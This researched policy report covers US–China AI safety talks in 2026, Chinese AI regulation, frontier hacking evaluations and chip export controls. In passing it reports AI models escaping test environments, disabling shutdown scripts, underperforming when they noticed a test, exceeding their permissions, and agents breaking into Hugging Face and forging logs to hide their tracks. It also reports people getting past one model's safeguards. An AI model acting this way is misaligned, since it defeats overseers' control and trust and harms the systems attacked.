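In remarks quoted by WYSO, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, told the companies that if their unreleased models were frightening enough to justify slowing down, they should "go ahead" and stop pretending they needed anyone's permission. He added that their motives were not purely altruistic, because they faced enormous product liability if their models enabled a serious cyberattack. Sacks had a point, since Altman told the UN Security Council that month that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. But a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful rival. And if both OpenAI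 and Anthropic took Sacks's advice, the American lead would shrink just as it would under a law, which the administration says the country must avoid.

The administration could make a better case by arguing from its own record that a lead gives defenders time. After Anthropic built Mythos, the Treasury worked with the 11 largest American banks to fix weaknesses in their software, and Bessent planned to do the same with smaller banks, according to The Daily Signal. If Chinese developers or criminals get similar hacking tools a few months later, they will find fewer holes to exploit. This is a good argument for staying ahead of attackers, provided that defenders can use the best models. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, safeguards on closed American models blocked the company's attempts to use them in its defence, its chief executive told the Security Council, and the company turned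 to an open-weight model from China, Roytburg reports. A few months' head start also helps much less against loss of control, because the first model to escape could well be the one that gives the US its lead.

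## What does the Chinese government want, and how does it regulate its own developers?

The Chinese government wants fast progress in AI as much as the American government does, but it supervises its developers much more closely. It wants the United Nations, rather than the United States, to lead on international rules. China's binding rules mostly govern what AI systems tell the public. Chinese officials now also describe losing control of AI as a serious danger, but mainly in documents that companies don't have to obey.

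### What Beijing asks of other countries

China's position has changed little since Xi set it out in the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. He wanted AI to stay under human control and developing countries to have a larger say in how the world governs it. He supported discussions at the United Nations about creating an international body for AI. He also opposed using technological monopolies and unilateral measures to disrupt the AI supply chain, an obvious reference to American chip controls.

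China added practical proposals in its Global AI Governance Action Plan, published in Shanghai in July 2025. Under the plan, governments would test AI systems for risks, share information about threats and help poorer countries build computing infrastructure. China had already won support for this kind of help in July 2024, when the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on helping countries develop their AI capacity, which more than 140 countries co-sponsored, according to Global Times' *Make AI governance a new ‘intersection’ for global cooperation*.

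Developing countries hold most of the votes at the United Nations, and many of them have reason to feel left out. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay in the Communist Party's theoretical journal Qiushi, Qing Yuan (2026) cites World Bank figures that place 87 per cent of large models and 91 per cent of the industry's venture capital in a few developed countries. The first figure looks high. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that Stanford University counted 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones in 2025, though Stanford and the World Bank may have used different years and definitions.

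Chinese diplomats repeated the position throughout the autumn of 2026. "No single country or enterprise can develop effective solutions on its own," the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 15 September, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). After the Washington summit, a reporter asked Guo whether the new AI Dialogue, a bilateral arrangement closer to what the Americans favour, marked a shift in China's stance. Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026) reports his answer that the United Nations should remain the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States.

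Wang Yi, the foreign minister, went a little further on 23 October, saying that the two countries should "jointly discuss globally-applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). This is in some tension with Guo's insistence that all countries should build the rules together. Beijing probably wants to discuss rules directly with Washington and also to have a UN process in which Washington cannot set them alone.

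"Human control" is the part of China's position that Americans find easiest to accept. It is also the vaguest, since it commits nobody to a particular test or limit. Thorbecke (2026) notes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Xi used the phrase at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 and again with Trump.

### What a developer in China must do

A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must comply with the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration. The chatbot's output must reflect "core socialist values" and must not incite subversion, among many other prohibitions.

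TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, turned these principles into a test in 2024. It told companies to write at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, ask the model a sample of them and show that at least 90 per cent of its answers were acceptable. Political content and discrimination account for more than half of the 31 risks, and a model could pass even if it were very good at breaking into computers.

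The 2023 measures also do not cover models that a company has not offered to the public. One of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was still unreleased. A Chinese company testing such a model internally would not yet have had to register it.

Since September 2025, companies running AI services have had to mark AI-generated text, images, sound and video with both a visible notice and a hidden label in the file's data. Platforms that distribute the material must check for the hidden label. These rules are a sensible defence against faked videos and rumours.

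The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has a broader but much less specific article on AI. It commits the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical standards, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it sets no particular test for developers to pass.

Regulators addressed loss of control more directly in May 2026, when the Cyberspace Administration, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. They named "operational loss of control" as a security risk and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. They also said that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* calls these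 provisions rules, while The Straits Times' article of the same title (2026) calls them guidelines. The word "guidelines" suggests that they are less strict than the registration system.

CNA reports that Chinese officials have begun drafting a mandatory national safety standard for AI agents. Brian Tse, who heads the research group Concordia AI, said it would be the first of its kind in the world.

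China still has no general AI law. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, said in August 2026 that the country was speeding up its research into one. On 3 November the National Development and Reform Commission promised faster legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). If "whole life cycle" includes training and internal testing, the new standards could cover the unreleased models that the 2023 measures leave out.

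| Measure | Does it bind developers? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures and registration (2023) | Yes, for services open to the public | Mainly content and social stability |
| Labelling rules (2025) | Yes | Content, especially fakes |
| AI article in the Cybersecurity Law (2026) | Barely; it mostly gives tasks to the state | AI risk in general |
| Policy on agents (May 2026) | Partly; accounts differ on how strict it is | Misbehaving agents, including "operational loss of control" |
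| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | No | Content, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk |
| Mandatory agent standard | Yes, once in force | Agent safety |
| General AI law | Not yet written | Undecided |

### The framework and its three versions

The AI Safety Governance Framework covers catastrophic risk in more detail than any of the binding rules. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 writes it under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance to carry out Xi's 2023 initiative.

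In the first version, published in September 2024, TC260 wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that obtained resources by itself, copied itself, became self-aware and competed with humans for control. In the second version, a year later, the committee added that AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence, and it made "preventing loss of control" a governing principle.

TC260 had real incidents to cite by the time it wrote *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), including escapes from test environments, models that disabled a shutdown script so that they could keep working, and models that deliberately did worse when they noticed a test. In the preface, TC260 writes that AI has begun to accelerate its own development through recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of this development will exceed human control. The committee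 also promises to work on shared norms for catastrophic risks.

Its advice on agents is for organisations to give each one an identity and only the permissions it needs, require a person to approve risky operations, and cancel an agent's credentials when it is retired. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* compares this to personnel management.

TC260's list of dangers also includes some that few American safety researchers would put there, such as "cognitive warfare" (attempts to manipulate how a population thinks) and threats to ideological security. It also lists foreign export controls as a safety risk, because they could cut off supplies of chips and software. A Chinese negotiator could therefore cite an official safety document when asking for looser chip controls. TC260 describes at length both the fear that technology will escape human control and the fear that it will escape the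 order of state and society, so OhmyNews oversimplifies when it attributes the first fear to Americans and the second to China.

### A stronger warning, first from a spy chief and then from a Party journal

On 13 September 2026, the day before TC260 released the third version, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, published an article in the Cyberspace Administration's magazine. Chen runs China's main civilian intelligence agency, and ministers in that post seldom write about technology in such detail. He listed six dangers, which Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* summarises:

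- Hostile forces could use AI to spread political rumours and stir up conflict.
- AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and easier.
- Foreign spies could collect more secrets, and careless Chinese users could leak data to foreign AI services.
- Countries with a lead in AI could use national security as an excuse to hold others back.
- AI is developing faster than the systems that govern society.
- AI is transforming warfare.

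Chen's article does not mention loss of control. It names Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability, but does not accuse anyone of using them against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, took the article to mean that Beijing would approach AI safety as a contest between adversaries and would not compromise on political security (World Journal, *中國國安部長警告*). That is a fair reading of Chen, but it is less convincing as a reading of the whole government, because officials at other agencies published quite different warnings that same month.

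The strongest of those warnings came two months later, on 16 November, when Qiushi published Qing Yuan's essay three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and even threaten human survival.

A commentary on Qiushi's website had already raised the idea in July. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong Yan, 2026) described the Hugging Face break-in and explained the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the whole planet into paperclips because nobody gave it another goal. But the commentary also presented sceptics' views and blamed the break-in on America's market-led approach. By November the warning had appeared in the journal itself, and the author quoted no sceptics.

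*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls the essay's language on existential risk (danger to humanity's survival) the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The post also cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence.

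Sheehan is right about the wording, but the recommendations are much milder. Qing Yuan wants firm safety limits but also room for industry to experiment, rejects any single model of regulation for all countries, and does not propose slowing AI development. Since the great powers distrust each other, Qing Yuan suggests that they begin by cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. This might build some trust, but it would do little about an AI that threatens human survival.

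### Is the concern sincere?

Chinese leaders clearly care about political control, because they enforce it on every public chatbot. It is less clear whether they care about losing control of AI or about its catastrophic misuse. Beijing may talk about these dangers mainly to look responsible abroad. TC260 published the third framework in both English and Chinese ten days before the Washington summit began, and Thorbecke thinks TC260 was clearly writing for Western readers.

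Diplomacy cannot explain all of China's statements about AI risk, however. TC260 described AI competing with humans for control two years before that summit. Qing Yuan wrote in Chinese, in a journal that Party officials read. Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, warned on 1 September about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. TC260 also acknowledged the main safety drawbacks of open-weight models, which Chinese developers specialise in, so it was not writing only to flatter China's industry.

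State researchers are also doing some of the technical work. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, repeated the kinds of tests in which models had misbehaved. Some frontier models exceeded their permissions and attacked real systems under certain conditions. Hu Naying, who helps run safety governance at the institute's AI division, reports this in Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026) and asks for independent testing of highly autonomous models before release. Hu thinks the incidents do not show that AI is generally out of control, but concedes that China still needs to improve how it tests for dangerous autonomous abilities and supervises models during development.

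Chinese scholars have gone further than officials in proposing ways to work with the United States. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a May 2026 article from Concordia AI, collects several of their proposals. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thinks a sweeping agreement is unrealistic and prefers narrow projects, such as technical exchanges on testing and joint exercises. She worries that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack by the other. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wants the two governments to jointly assess risks that cross borders, including agents that escape control.

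Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanging safety incident reports and methods for testing models, but only if both countries share them. She writes that China would not accept being "folded passively" into systems that the United States had defined alone. These scholars do not speak for the government, but they published detailed proposals about shared dangers around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing, which suggests that officials did not consider the subject off limits.

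The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations is closer to power. War on the Rocks' *Lost in Translation* describes it as a research arm of Chen's ministry. In a report published on the day Trump arrived, the institute's researchers warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and argued that only China and the United States could lead the world towards a solution. *Lost in Translation* also points to the report's phrase "strategic stalemate", which Mao Zedong used for the middle phase of a long war, when the weaker side gathers strength before it counterattacks. On that reading, Beijing sees cooperation as a stage in a contest it still means to win. That may well be right, but the warning about AI could still be true. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear weapons for decades while each hoped to outlast the other.

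Most of the evidence against Beijing's sincerity comes from its priorities. In the third framework itself, TC260 calls promoting innovation and development the "first priority". The government's 2025 AI Plus plan aims to spread AI through science, industry, public administration and daily life (Cowhig, 2026, *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*). Some industry leaders would like to go faster. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said that Chinese developers might need to speed up until they could "also feel the risks" that Americans were debating, according to Thorbecke. Xu acknowledged the need for balance, but speeding up until the risks can be felt is a poor plan if the danger is loss of control.

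Officials who wanted stricter rules would also have to persuade a sceptical industry. In September a DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, wrote that slacking off or sabotaging his company's training would achieve nothing, because other companies would build the same models anyway. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* reports that readers in Chinese online technology communities overwhelmingly supported him, and that some dismissed Amodei's talk of major risks as alarmism. But in a recent paper that lists the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as an author, DeepSeek's engineers warn that agents can behave in "untrustworthy" ways.

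Chinese companies also publish little about how they test for dangerous abilities. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British government test environment in August, outside researchers reported it, and Moonshot did not answer Reuters' request for comment. Chinese standards allow a developer to hire an outside assessor, The Straits Times notes, but do not require it.

A government can take the dangers of AI seriously and still refuse to let its main rival supervise the response, so China's refusal of outside limits is weaker evidence of indifference than it looks. Beijing has not proposed placing independent monitors inside its laboratories, and Cai's condition rules out a system designed in Washington. But Trump also rejects international regulation, and no American laboratory has offered to admit Chinese inspectors.

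Chinese leaders probably worry about losing control of AI, since the party is so determined to control everything else. They have not yet shown that they would accept much economic cost to prevent it, though they have accepted such costs for other reasons. According to CNA, Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months in 2023 while the Cyberspace Administration finished its rules on generative AI. Those rules were mainly about content. No similar delay over loss of control is publicly known, and the mandatory standard for agents will be an early test of whether regulators would impose one.

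## How did the models of 2026 bring the two governments back to talks?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company would not release it to the public. Seventeen days later, according to Geopolitechs, a US Treasury official told the media that AI would be on the agenda when Trump visited Beijing. A truce in the trade war had made that visit possible, but it was Mythos that got officials talking about AI safety. Mythos also made China more suspicious, because Chinese organisations could not use it.

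### What Mythos could do, and how quickly other models passed it

To break into a system, a hacker has to find a flaw in its software and then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Anthropic's researchers worried most about the exploits. Mythos could build the parts of an exploit and join them into a complete attack, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*.

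Outside testers confirmed much of this. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that the model solved 73 per cent of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also tested Mythos on The Last Ones, a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

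The Last Ones was an easy target, though, because nobody was defending it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it was given network access.

Sceptics still thought that Anthropic was exaggerating. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which mostly supports Anthropic. Across about 15 benchmarks, which mainly measure how well models write exploits, Mythos was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (with a plausible range of three to 13 months).

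Mythos's advantage in finding flaws was less clear. Companies with access to it disclosed a far larger number of serious flaws than before, but they were also spending far more on the search, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete an AISI network attack from start to finish. AISI had estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 both beat the faster estimate, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra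 then solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges set by the security company Irregular, up from 17 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

AISI spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would crack it. On 1 December it announced that two had. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

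| Simulated network | Model | Full takeovers | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: weakly defended, with a planted route in | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 attempts | not given |
| Zero Energy: hardened, with no planted route | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 attempts | 15.4 hours, $168 |

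The rise is clear, though the networks differ too much to express it as a single percentage. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists three caveats: AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human or AI defenders responded to the attack, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

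### Who was allowed to use them

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave Mythos to selected organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon's cloud business, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. By early July these organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's figures in Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026). Chinese users of American software presumably benefited from the repairs, but Chinese companies could not use Mythos to check their own systems.

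Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials first saw the model as American hype or a pretext to restrict China's access. They then began to worry that American companies could build powerful hacking tools and keep them from China, while China's telecom networks and logistics systems remained exposed. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, suggested in the same forum that Washington consider letting China share in the defensive uses. Instead, Washington soon denied access to all foreign countries.

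On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

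The letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got round Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify some software flaws. Less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and the government lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days. Access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

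The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) gives a different explanation, linking the shutdown to a hacking incident connected with China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that the government did not publish the order, so outsiders cannot use its text to determine which explanation is right. Anthropic has an interest in making the cause look trivial, but its account is much more specific and names another large company that could have contradicted it.

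The order changed little for people in China, where Anthropic already restricted its products, and Beijing does not appear to have commented on it publicly. But it showed that Washington could cut off foreigners' access to an American model overnight. The Reuters correspondent Chen (2026) reported in *Exclusive-US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* that by July Chinese authorities were considering limits on overseas access to China's most powerful models, partly because of Mythos. Just before the September talks, a blog affiliated with Chinese state media criticised Anthropic and insisted that any limits on frontier models must apply equally to both countries.

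### A danger that neither could shut out alone

Restricting Mythos could only delay the spread of its capabilities. Amodei told CNBC that Chinese models might be six to twelve months behind Mythos, according to Geopolitechs. If only one of the two countries restricted such models, criminals or terrorists could get one from the other. The problem is worse for open-weight models.

Bessent had a particular reason to worry because he was responsible for the financial system. Singer recalls that Bessent had warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale. Singer adds that a model capable of such attacks could do catastrophic harm anywhere, whether its developer was in San Francisco or Shenzhen.

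There is less evidence about what Chinese officials feared. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University wrote before the summit that AI was giving non-state actors the ability to attack computers and misuse biology, and the state security ministry's research institute cited Mythos as an example of how fast AI was advancing. But Lee's account suggests that Chinese officials worried at least as much about what American companies might do with the technology. Both governments had an interest in keeping hacking tools from criminals, but each also regarded the other country as part of the threat.

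### The Beijing summit

The trade negotiators prepared the summit, and AI was part of that work. On 6 May the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering regular talks on three AI risks. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) summarises them: frontier models that fail or escape control, autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably, and large attacks by non-state actors using open models. On 7 May China's foreign ministry said it had no information to offer. On 13 May Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, his usual counterpart in the trade talks, in South Korea to prepare for the summit, according to Daily Sabah's *Top US, Chinese officials hold talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit*.

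Trump and Xi met in Beijing over the next two days. After the first day, Bessent announced the AI talks in a CNBC interview. "The two AI superpowers are going to start talking," he said, and described his planned protocol against misuse by non-state actors. Lawder reported for Reuters that Bessent wanted both the most innovation and the highest level of safety. Bessent also said he expected another big jump in ability from Google's and OpenAI's next models, and that the government was consulting both companies about when to release them.

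Trump was vaguer, saying on the flight home that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", according to Fudan University. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit does not mention AI. It covers 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm exports, rare earths, beef and poultry, and presents new boards of trade and investment as the "cornerstone" of the agreement. Bessent, by contrast, had ranked the AI protocol among the summit's three most important achievements, beside trade and investment.

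On 19 May, Beijing confirmed the talks but not Bessent's version of them. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), Guo says that the presidents agreed to launch a "government-to-government dialogue on AI". He does not mention a protocol, non-state actors or a date. He wants the two countries to promote the development of AI as well as its governance, for the benefit of the whole world.

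The difference mattered because Bessent's narrow agenda about criminals would have let the United States avoid awkward questions about American laboratories, chip controls and the American government's own use of AI. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had called before the summit for a "race to the top" on safety, in which the two countries would "check brakes before setting off", as *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports. By July, analysts told Reuters, Beijing's priorities were Mythos, how Washington would control the release of future frontier models, and whether it would restrict Chinese open-weight models.

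Semafor reported that American specialists disagreed, though not along party lines, about whether to hold talks. Some saw value in a channel but distrusted China, while others thought a dialogue could backfire. Chris McGuire, a former technology official at the National Security Council, thought talks could help relations but wanted tighter export controls at the same time.

### Why the talks slipped to September

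Bessent said in May that meetings could start "within the next four to eight weeks", or by about mid-July. China never confirmed that timetable. On 21 July, Chen reported that the talks would take place in September, probably before Xi's visit to Washington on the 24th, and that preparations were still at an early stage.

Neither government explained the delay, but the timetable was probably unrealistic. The Biden administration had needed six months to get from the Woodside summit to the Geneva talks, and in July 2026 Chinese officials expected to spend another month deciding which ministries to send. One source told Chen that Beijing wanted technical discussions this time rather than political ones. The Americans had complained about too much politics in Geneva, so Beijing had good reason to choose its delegation more carefully.

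Washington was not ready either. The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 took up most of June, and by early September the administration had still not released the criteria for reviewing frontier models under Trump's June order. American officials would have struggled to explain to China how the United States controlled such models while they were still deciding how to do it.

The presidents' calendar gave both governments another reason to wait. Chinese officials saw the AI talks as a major result for the September summit, according to Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, and a meeting in June would have produced that result too early. Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026) reports that possible trade deals came first when Bessent and He held a video call in late July to prepare for Xi's visit. The plans were still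 unsettled on 4 September, when Chen's sources expected talks in mid-September but a Treasury spokesperson said the two sides "may meet in October".

### Did Mythos cause the talks?

The argument that Mythos brought the two governments back to talks rests largely on timing. Shortly before the summit, Bessent said that the previous month had brought "a step change in the power of one large language model", almost certainly Mythos. Geopolitechs compares Mythos to the Chernobyl disaster, which led governments to agree on reporting nuclear accidents after years of argument alone had achieved less.

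But the summit did not depend on Mythos. Trade negotiators were already preparing Trump's visit in March, before Anthropic announced the model, and a former American negotiator expected up to four meetings between the leaders that year, according to ThePrint. Trump and Xi had agreed in Busan the previous October to cooperate on AI. Triolo thinks the main purpose in Beijing was to reaffirm the trade truce. AI was an attractive addition because agreeing to talk about it required neither president to give anything up.

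The truce cannot be the whole explanation, because it had lasted more than five months without a single official meeting on AI safety. China was not obviously the obstacle either. In January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos for the official dialogue to resume, and in Munich in February, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. Neither spoke for the Chinese government, but the Trump administration had shown even less interest, and it changed its mind only after Mythos appeared.

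Because of the truce, the two governments had a meeting and negotiators, and Mythos gave Washington a reason to use them to discuss AI safety. Trump and Xi would probably have repeated their general promise from Busan without Mythos. If there had been no truce, the two governments might still have talked, as they did in Geneva on the day of new American tariffs, but probably later and with less attention from their presidents.

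The four-month delay suggests that neither government was badly frightened in May. Events over the summer gave them more to discuss. On 21 July, the day Reuters reported the September date, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Investigators later found that nearly 700 AI agents had taken part and had forged logs to hide their tracks. Bessent had proposed the talks to keep powerful models away from criminals, but no criminal was involved in the break-in. By September the Americans wanted to discuss monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI, and had floated the idea that laboratories in both countries should "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks.

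## How did chips and copied models become part of the safety dispute?

American officials treat their country's lead in AI as a safety measure, so they can see anything that helps China catch up as a safety problem. Advanced chips and the outputs of American models both help. Washington restricts the chips and accuses Chinese companies of stealing the outputs, while Beijing sees both actions as economic rivalry presented as security. The chip controls appear to hold Chinese laboratories back. There is good evidence that Chinese companies trained their models on the outputs of American ones without permission, but much less evidence of how far their success depends on it.

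### Why chips limit what a laboratory can train

A developer trains a frontier model by running calculations on many thousands of chips for weeks or months. With fewer or slower chips, it has to train a smaller model or wait longer, and it can try fewer ideas. According to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 10,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips would make a system comparable to those behind the GPT-4 generation of models. American laboratories now run systems of more than 100,000 chips.

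Chinese companies also make AI chips, but their customers increasingly use them to run finished models and still rely on Nvidia's chips to train new ones. DeepSeek tried repeatedly to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, failed, and went back to Nvidia. According to a leaked transcript of a May 2026 meeting, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors he had wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and had received 16,000. He reportedly expected the shortage to last about three years. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine.

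### What China may buy

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has changed the restrictions more than once since then. Early in Trump's second term, his administration banned the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. In December 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which is roughly six times as powerful.

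In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, dropped its presumption that it would refuse licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. It promised to judge each application separately, according to its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) sets out the main conditions: Nvidia may send China no more than half as many of these chips as it ships to American customers, independent testers must check them in the United States, and the US government charges a 25 per cent tariff as they pass through the country. More advanced chips remain off limits. In November Trump suggested that China might get Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the best, according to CNA's *Warm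 embrace, fragile truce*.

The Chinese government was then reluctant to let companies buy the chips. By mid-May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia had not delivered any. A source told Reuters that Chinese buyers had pulled back after guidance from their own government (Khaleej Times, *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms*, 2026). The National Development and Reform Commission later began approving purchases one at a time. ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 chips each, while around 600,000 remained in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland.

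Chinese officials also gave security as a reason for keeping American chips out. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, and the government barred state-funded data centres from using foreign AI chips.

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said, without giving a reason, that the company had stopped shipping H200 chips to China. American policy still allows the sales.

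### The November rule on rented chips

Chinese companies could also use advanced American chips by renting them abroad. A company in Beijing could train a model over the internet in a Malaysian data centre, without the chips ever entering China. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand suddenly joined the world's top importers of AI chips.

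Since October 2023 American rules had barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it was unclear whether renting out computing power counted. The Commerce Department partly clarified this in guidance issued in May 2026. As Holland & Knight (2026) explain, a Chinese-owned company needed a licence wherever it operated, but genuine data-centre operators could keep using the chips they had "until further notice".

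The department released a much stricter rule on 16 November, which took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The requirement also applies to a data centre that already has the chips and later starts serving Chinese customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already provide that much have 90 days to get a licence. If a data centre will not identify its customers, the supplier must assume the data centre is breaking the rule.

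Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the recipient is an American company and the supplier reports the shipments. The department thinks these countries are more likely than others to pass chips on to forbidden users.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the department's measure of computing power. That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or about 330 of Nvidia's newer chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The law firm WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Biden administration rule, which the government never enforced and has now repealed, would have let exporters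 send more than twice as much computing power without a licence.

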